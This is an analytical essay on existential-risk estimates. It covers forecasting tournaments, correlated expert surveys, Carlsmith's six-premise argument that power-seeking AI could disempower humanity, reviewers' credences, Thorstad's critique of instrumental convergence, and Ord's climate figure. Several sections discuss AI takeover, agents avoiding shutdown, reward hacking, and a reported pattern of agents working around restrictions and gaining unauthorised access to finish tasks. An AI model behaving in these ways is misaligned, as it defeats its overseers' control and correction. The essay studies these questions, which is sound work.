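By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Language models scored far higher than participants had expected on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According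 to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%.

This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about AI, but it changes the estimate of extinction risk only slightly. Suppose someone trusted the two groups equally at first, then treated those averages as a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in the experts' favour. She would now give the AI experts about 72% of the weight, and her estimate of extinction risk from AI would rise from 1.7% to 2.3%.

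The error also concerns only how fast AI advances, which is one part of the question. Suppose a superforecaster gets 0.38% by giving dangerously powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 0.76% chance of killing everyone if it does. If he becomes certain that it will arrive, his estimate doubles to 0.76%, which is still a quarter of the AI experts' figure. To go higher, he must also raise the chance that such AI would kill everyone. Fast progress could give him some reason to do so, because people would have less time to make the systems safe, but he can learn little from scores on mathematics tests about how dangerous the systems will be.

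In 2026 the institute put further questions to experts and forecasters, including one in late spring about a disaster caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports in Greek, called the institute's polls the best attempt its writer knew of to predict AI's effects, and concluded that AI probably won't kill us all but that the odds are worryingly high. Most of humanity would survive a disaster that killed 10% of people, so the answers can't replace estimates of extinction.

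In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts also see about a 25% chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be a political disaster, but an existential catastrophe only if the regimes or their effects lasted.

### Shared sources

A thousand opinions are worth much less than a thousand independent ones if the people who hold them have made the same mistakes. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of opinions. If there are n respondents, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is as informative as averaging this many independent ones:

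n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the question that set no time limit on extinction or disempowerment. If the correlation between their errors was only 0.1, their answers were worth about ten independent opinions. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but researchers who attend the same conferences and read the same arguments probably share some errors.

Kauk gave the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, so they agreed far more closely than the researchers did. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published surveys. It would be a mistake to count their answers as 241 independent estimates.

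The AI researchers probably copied less, since their answers ranged much more widely and didn't simply follow the news. Two well-publicised letters about the dangers of AI appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, yet the medians stayed the same and the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%.

People who speak publicly are a more selective group. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high for such an outcome. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed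 mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

The leaders of effective altruism are another small group whose estimates influence many others. Bentham's Bulldog defends them in *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, where "epistemics" means how people form and test beliefs. He used to wonder whether the movement had done enough research before deciding that engineered pandemics were a bigger existential risk than nuclear weapons, or that AI was a major one. After meeting its leading thinkers and joining Forethought, a research organisation, he became much more confident in them. He reports that more than ten years of full-time work went into *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book on longtermism, and that many clever people examined its arguments before publication. He thinks listeners should treat a claim that Ord or MacAskill makes in a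 talk as an expert's considered conclusion.

As another example of Ord's fairness, Bentham's Bulldog says that Ord gives all the best arguments against a sudden, rapid improvement in AI happening soon, even though Ord thinks such an improvement is reasonably likely. Someone who argues that hard against his own view is less likely to miss an obvious objection.

Careful vetting is useful evidence against the suspicion that the movement's leaders made up their figures carelessly, but it works much better on arguments than on numbers. A colleague can notice that a step doesn't follow, but may have no way to tell that one in 30 should have been one in 300. Reviewers who share the author's prior are also unlikely to object to a number that seems reasonable to them.

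### When to defer

Deferring to a surgeon about an operation is usually sensible because surgeons see how their patients recover, they mostly agree about common procedures, and a patient can't easily check their reasoning. AI researchers are in a similar position when they predict whether a training method will work, because they soon find out. The case for deferring to them about extinction is weaker, because they have had no such feedback, they disagree enormously about the risk, and the main arguments are public, so others can assess them.

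Once we have checked the reasons behind an opinion, the opinion itself may add little. Suppose 40 doctors recommend a drug because of the same trial, and we discover that the trial's staff mixed up the patients who took the drug with those who didn't. The number of doctors who relied on that trial is no longer a reason to take the drug. But if some of them have also watched their own patients improve, their recommendations are still some evidence that the drug works.

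Thorstad follows this approach in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He first acknowledges that pioneers such as Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are concerned, and that in surveys many researchers express sympathy for claims of risk. He then examines a leading argument for the danger, that AI systems will seek power, and finds it unconvincing.

That is a fair way to treat experts who are worried because of the argument. But the surveys mostly record probabilities without reasons, and a researcher who can't remember thinking about the subject is unlikely to have relied on Carlsmith's six premises. Refuting the premises would not change that researcher's 5% estimate, though there is also little reason to defer to it.

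Defenders have a better case for deferring to people at the leading AI companies, who may know about unpublished results. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey think these people are probably underrepresented in it because their employers publish less than they used to. Outsiders can't tell how much this unpublished knowledge supports a high estimate. Staff who want others to rely on it should publish as much of it as they safely can.

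AI Impacts makes a more modest claim for its surveys. Grace writes that people have often assumed nobody working in AI worries about extinction, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax. The surveys show that assumption is false. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and would rather people urgently investigate the danger than act on the exact numbers.

A critic should still adjust her estimate somewhat in response to expert surveys. Suppose she is 95% confident that the evidence supports a risk of one in 600 and 5% confident that it supports one in ten. Her overall estimate is then about 0.66%. If she thinks the survey results are twice as likely if the higher figure is right, her estimate should rise to about 1.1%. For it to reach 5%, she would have to think the results about 18 times as likely. Evidence that strong is hard to get from people who disagree so widely, have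 no track record on the question, and may share many of their sources.

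## Replies that argued the evidence behind the figures

Some defenders explained the reasoning behind their estimates. Carlsmith did this for AI in the most detail. He listed the steps to a catastrophe, gave each a probability, and published other people's objections. Ord's estimate for climate change is harder to defend this way, because much of it allows for dangers nobody can describe.

### Carlsmith's case for 5%

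Carlsmith considers "strategic" AI systems, meaning ones that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks. Each of his premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the credences:

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build strategic AI systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
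| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, such as $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
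| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He begins by arguing that human intelligence has let people reshape the planet as no other species has, and that the human brain is probably far from the limit of possible intelligence. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and computer chips run about ten million times faster. If we build agents much more intelligent than we are, our future might depend on them as the future of chimpanzees depends on us.

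Carlsmith admits that this comparison is far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people will design and train their AI systems.

The central step is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal. Unlike a leaking nuclear plant, an AI system with a faulty objective might try to stop people from fixing it, because the fix would prevent it from achieving that objective.

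Carlsmith's total is very sensitive to his credences. If he raised each of the first five by about 15%, so that 40% became 46%, the total would double to about 10%. If he halved all five, it would fall to about one in 620, close to Thorstad's estimate for all hazards. A sceptic can therefore reach a low figure without assigning any premise a probability below 20%. But the sceptic should explain why all five of Carlsmith's credences would be too high, since errors in different directions would partly cancel.

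### Twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy published twelve reviews of the report, with Carlsmith's replies. The reviewers included four philosophers (Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Wallace and Thorstad), two forecasters (Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland), and the AI researchers Neel Nanda and Nate Soares. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, Leopold Aschenbrenner and two anonymous reviewers wrote the rest. Aschenbrenner and others completed a form that allowed short answers and asked for rough probabilities, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

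| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
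| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
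| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The reviewers' median is about 2.75%, roughly half of Carlsmith's original estimate and 16 times Thorstad's one in 600. The reviewers weren't a representative sample. Open Philanthropy approached some of them directly and told the Global Priorities Institute, where Tarsney and Thorstad worked, that it would welcome reviews. Open Philanthropy made little effort to find mainstream machine learning researchers.

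Thorstad's total is about one in five million. He was more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build strategic AI systems, but he gave much lower probabilities to the third and fifth premises, which account for most of the gap between their totals. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each of those two and kept his other answers, his total would have been about 0.7%.

His answer to the third premise is very confident. It implies that in 999 out of 1,000 futures where strategic AI systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them, safe ones are not much harder to build. Weak arguments for the premise justify lowering a credence of 40%, but he would need positive evidence that alignment is manageable to lower it to 0.1%. His total is also thousands of times lower than the one in 600 he has given for all hazards. The review covered only one kind of catastrophe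 and an earlier deadline, but multiplying probabilities may also have given him a lower number than he would have chosen directly.

In his review, Thorstad asked for clearer accounts of planning and of how much a system must understand about power, and for a better positive argument for instrumental convergence. He also doubted that humanity would lose power permanently. Carlsmith addressed the point about planning in an exchange published as Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith explained that he included planning and an understanding of power in his definition because instrumental convergence depends on them.

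Carlsmith also gave reasons to doubt that every capable system would plan in this way. Squirrels hide nuts for the winter without taking every other step that might help them survive it. AlphaStar, an AI system, carries out clever plans in the computer game StarCraft that would not generalise to strategic action elsewhere. If AI systems do difficult work in the same limited way, they may not seek power outside their tasks. Carlsmith considered that possible, which helps explain why he gave the third premise a probability of only 40%.

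Tarsney's estimate was much closer to Carlsmith's. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith that people would avoid very damaging failures, and he thought it plausible that in some scenarios humans should have given AI systems power but hadn't. Carlsmith agrees that humans needn't always keep power, but his report concerns systems that take it without our consent, and he gives a 95% chance that losing power this way would be an existential catastrophe. Even if Tarsney had accepted that figure, his total would have risen only from 3.5% to about 4.2%.

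Aschenbrenner thought other powerful actors could keep a misaligned system in check. He compared such a system to a hostile country with a large army and many capable people that still can't do whatever it wants. His argument is a good reason to doubt the fifth premise if many systems have similar abilities, but a weaker one if a single system gets far ahead.

Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all doubted that strategic AI systems would be feasible by 2070, putting the probability at 10 to 30%. AI has advanced so quickly since they wrote that these figures now look too low. If each raised that probability to 90% and changed nothing else, their overall estimates would be about 15%, 1.9% and 1.2% respectively. Wallace might also change his other answers, because he suspected that anyone who knew how to build such systems would understand the systems' goals fairly well.

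### Soares and the multiple-stage fallacy

Soares used a shorter, three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument. He gave an 85% chance that people could build strategic AI systems by 2070, a 95% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to deploy, and a 95% chance that the dangerous ones would then cause an existential catastrophe. These probabilities multiply to about 77%, which he thought was still a bit low.

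Carlsmith had given the same three premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. He and Soares differed most on the last one, and if Soares had accepted 20% for it, his overall estimate would have been about 16%.

Soares expected AI to become dangerous abruptly. For instance, a system that can do 90% of the reasoning needed to design deadly microscopic machines can't build machines that are 90% as deadly. People might therefore get little warning before a system could kill everyone, and he expected them to respond badly to whatever warning they got. Carlsmith answered that most technologies improve gradually. Early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and years passed before one could cross the Atlantic.

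Carlsmith found another of Soares's examples more convincing. Soares said he could do things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. A modest increase in the quality of an AI system's thinking might similarly let it do things that no number of weaker systems could. This is a reason to take sudden progress seriously, but it doesn't show that the new abilities would include taking over the world.

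Soares also suspected that multiplying the probabilities of many premises tends to make a risk look too small, a mistake known as the multiple-stage fallacy. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If six premises should each get 95%, the conclusion has about a 74% chance, but someone who cautiously gives each one 80% gets about 26%.

People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when they judge the later ones. Suppose a disaster requires three separate failures by governments. Governments are equally likely to be competent, in which case each failure has a 10% chance, or incompetent, in which case each has a 90% chance. Before anything happens, each failure has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. But the first failure is evidence that governments are incompetent, which makes the second more likely. The correct probability of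 all three is 36.5%.

It is easy to make this mistake with Carlsmith's fifth premise. By that stage of the argument, people have deployed power-seeking systems, which have done enormous damage. Anyone estimating the chance that people will regain control has to imagine a world that failed to prevent this.

A list of premises can also leave out other ways to reach the same conclusion. Carlsmith responded to this in a forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The two important omissions he could think of were that people might deploy dangerous systems by accident, or build them out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He said he would probably add only one or two percentage points for such cases. He doubted that they made up more than about half the risk, and even half would raise his total only to about 10%.

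His three-premise version also came to about 5%, but he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so the match is weak evidence that the longer list had not biased him.

Kokotajlo's answers suggest how large the correction might be. His six credences multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%, partly because he worried about the fallacy. The same proportional correction would raise Carlsmith's 5.1% to about 7.7%, and Soares's estimate would still be ten times higher.

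One commenter on the draft thought that a 5% estimate was too confident that no catastrophe would happen. The commenter argued that if a catastrophe is coming, a careful study should not leave its author 95% confident that it isn't, but acknowledged that this depends on the claim. For example, if an urn contains balls of seventeen colours, including magenta, you should be confident that the next ball won't be magenta, even though one of the colours has to come up.

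Another commenter, who had forecasting experience, defended breaking predictions into steps. People tend to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen, and thinking about everything it requires often lowers their estimate. But someone who lists several routes to a disaster may give too much weight to how many there are.

Carlsmith accepted that multiplying premises can mislead, but he thought a single overall number could hide how many things had to happen. In the comments on his draft, he put his own estimate between 0.1% and 40%. Thorstad's total is 5,000 times lower than the bottom of that range, and Soares's is about twice the top. The fact that multiplying premises can mislead is a good reason to check for missing routes and inconsistent assumptions, but it doesn't settle whether the third premise deserves 40% or 95%.

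Lifland also objected to Carlsmith's question, which is whether humanity will avoid a catastrophe by 2070. Lifland would instead ask what it would take to reach a point where a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If humanity gets to 2070 with dangerous systems only barely under control, that counts as survival in Carlsmith's argument, though people would still be in danger. Lifland put the risk from Carlsmith's scenario at 30%, and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35 to 40%.

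### From useful power to catastrophic power

Carlsmith published a revised version of his argument as a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). It kept the same six steps in a slightly shorter form. Thorstad answered it in his June 2026 paper on instrumental convergence. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
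- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts the first claim but denies that it establishes the other two. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In 2023 he made the same point on his blog using toddlers and toads, which could achieve more of their goals with more power but show no sign of trying to overthrow humanity. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* contains an earlier version of the argument.

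The usual argument for bridging the gap is that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that a system can be misaligned without being dangerous. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea has a faulty goal but no reason to take over the world. To support Carlsmith's argument, the fault must be serious enough for the system to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to achieve its goal.

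Researchers have plenty of smaller examples. They rewarded one system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head, because the reward failed to capture what the designers wanted. Another system learned to open chests with keys, but when it was placed somewhere with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. It had learned a goal that stopped working in a new environment.

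Thorstad argues that more capable systems should make fewer such mistakes because they understand more. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being superintelligent with the sole goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a language model can recognise a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about how an agent would behave, because a system can recognise that a plan is wrong and still carry it out.

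Another way to bridge the gap is mathematical. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between different states and receive a reward in each one. They defined the power of a state s as:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. The average is over the different sets of rewards the agent might have.

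Turner and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense, states that leave an agent with more options usually have more power. A simplified example shows why they expect agents to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent can end up in four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only six of the 24 ways to assign those rewards, so the agent does best by staying on in the other 18.

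Thorstad objects that counting options can give the opposite answer. In his example, instead of switching itself off, the agent can enter "Dreamland", a set of 97 harmless states in which it counts sheep forever, or it can stay active and end up in one of three other states. If every state has a different reward, the highest reward is in Dreamland in 97% of the possible arrangements. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep, and we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

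A defender might reply that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same and wouldn't value them separately. Thorstad finds that plausible, but this reply also undermines the original argument. If having many similar states doesn't make Dreamland attractive, the number of states available after staying on doesn't establish much about what agents will want.

He also doubts that the arrangements are equally realistic. There are many ways to harm an old woman who needs help crossing the road and only a few ways to help her, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. We would need to know how training shapes an AI system's values, which the mathematics leaves out. Staying on also doesn't require taking over the world. An agent that wants to save whales might also keep its options open, and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has pointed out that disempowering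 humans could remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

These are strong objections to any argument that moves directly from the usefulness of power to catastrophe, but Carlsmith's argument relies on a weaker claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. His fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in very damaging ways, and his fifth allows their combined effects to disempower humanity. If 10,000 employees each steal a small amount from their employer, together they might bankrupt the company even though none of them intends to. Similarly, many AI systems might each take a little control without any of them aiming to take it all.

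Thorstad's conclusion is also compatible with a substantial risk. He argues that the main defences of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit don't establish it, and Carlsmith never claimed that a catastrophe was likely. A reader persuaded by the paper might lower the probabilities of Carlsmith's third and fifth premises from 40% to 10% each. Carlsmith's original total would then fall to about 0.3%, a sixteenth of what it was, but still nearly twice Thorstad's estimate for all hazards.

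### AI systems that exceed their instructions

In recent years, developers and outside evaluators have seen AI agents do things nobody authorised. Some have worked around restrictions or obtained access nobody had given them, usually to complete a task.

This evidence counts against the idea that an AI system that understands human wishes will reliably respect them. It also gives some support to Goal Pursuit, because access to more computers is a form of power, and these agents recognised its usefulness and acted on it. Thorstad could no longer object that people have seen such behaviour only in very simple systems.

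Rule-breaking to finish a task is much less informative about Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that does this may not try to keep its access afterwards, and might stop if the harm to people were severe enough. We would learn more from whether agents keep seeking power when they no longer need it, and whether they give it up when someone tries to correct them.

Suppose someone thinks this behaviour was 90% likely if AI systems will eventually pursue catastrophic amounts of power, and 45% likely if they will only ever break smaller rules. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a person who began with a credence of 40% in the first possibility should move to about 57%, and one who began with 0.1% should move to about 0.2%. The evidence should raise both estimates but leave them far apart.

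### Ord's climate estimate and unknown dangers

In his 2020 review of *The Precipice*, James Fodor challenged Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, which are much larger than Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 for climate change. The known evidence on climate change was fairly reassuring, and Ord found no convincing way for warming to destroy humanity's potential, but he kept some probability for effects that nobody had identified.

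Halstead's *Climate change and longtermism* examines the known dangers over hundreds of pages. For example, it projects that seas will rise by about 75 centimetres this century under current policies, and by ten metres over 10,000 years. That would transform coastlines, but people would have a long time to move. Halstead concluded that the existential risk from climate change was negligible.

The best argument for keeping a higher estimate is that even a careful analysis can miss something. In an online discussion of climate risk, one commenter argued that effects such as mass migration would not kill everyone before people found ways for some to survive. Another broadly agreed but doubted that reasoning of this kind could make anyone more than 99.9% confident. The second commenter also found it hard to justify the chance of runaway warming that Halstead's report implies, which the commenter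 put below 0.001%. A remaining doubt of 0.1% is exactly Ord's one in 1,000. If the known dangers contribute almost nothing, we can write the risk as:

P(existential catastrophe) ≈ P(analysis missed something important) × P(catastrophe, given that it did)

If there is a 5% chance that researchers have missed something important, and a 2% chance that what they missed would cause an existential catastrophe, the resulting risk is one in 1,000. Someone who thinks Ord should have counted only the risk from known mechanisms must explain why one of these numbers is practically zero.

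Critics can answer that this argument would support almost any estimate. Multiplying 1% by 0.1% instead gives a risk of one in 100,000, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the higher numbers. The same reasoning also applies to every other large change humans are making to the planet. If we assigned each of 100 independent changes a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in some way nobody has described, the total risk would be about 9.5%.

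Evidence can still put some limits on the unknown part of the risk. Earth was much warmer about 50 million years ago, and mammals survived, which makes it less likely that heat alone would trigger some unknown process that kills everyone. That survival is less reassuring about farming, trade and governments, because none of them existed then.

Some of Halstead's critics suggested that an unidentified danger might come from cascading risks, which they said he had neglected. In a cascade, one failure causes another, as when a drought leads to a food crisis and then a war. Halstead replied that he had considered these risks implicitly and that discussing them more explicitly would not change his conclusions. He also rejected the idea that societies are so closely connected that mild changes in climate could bring them down. The critics' argument would be stronger if they estimated how likely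 each failure was to cause the next, since a long chain of possible events can still be very unlikely.

Climate change could add to existential risk by increasing the risk from war, which involves no mysterious process. But if warming increased the risk from nuclear war, which Ord puts at one in 1,000, by a tenth, the extra one in 10,000 could be included under either climate change or nuclear war. Including it under both would count the same danger twice.

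Four years after his book, Ord judged in *The Precipice Revisited* that the risk from climate change had fallen. That risk depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much warming the emissions cause, and how much harm the warming does. One commenter noted that serious harms may begin at lower temperatures than scientists once expected, by about one degree for some harms. The commenter estimated this by eye from a chart, which they also treated with some scepticism. If expected warming has fallen from 4°C to 2.7°C, a one-degree drop in the temperatures at which harms begin would cancel most of the improvement.

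Good news about emissions should also lower the estimate for unknown dangers, if those dangers mainly come with extreme warming. Suppose there was once a 10% chance of extreme warming and a 1% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe in some unknown way. The risk was then one in 1,000. If new evidence reduces the chance of extreme warming to 1%, the risk falls to one in 10,000, even though we know no more about how the catastrophe would happen. Ord's view that the risk has fallen fits this reasoning, but a fall in the risk doesn't show whether one in 1,000 was a reasonable starting estimate.
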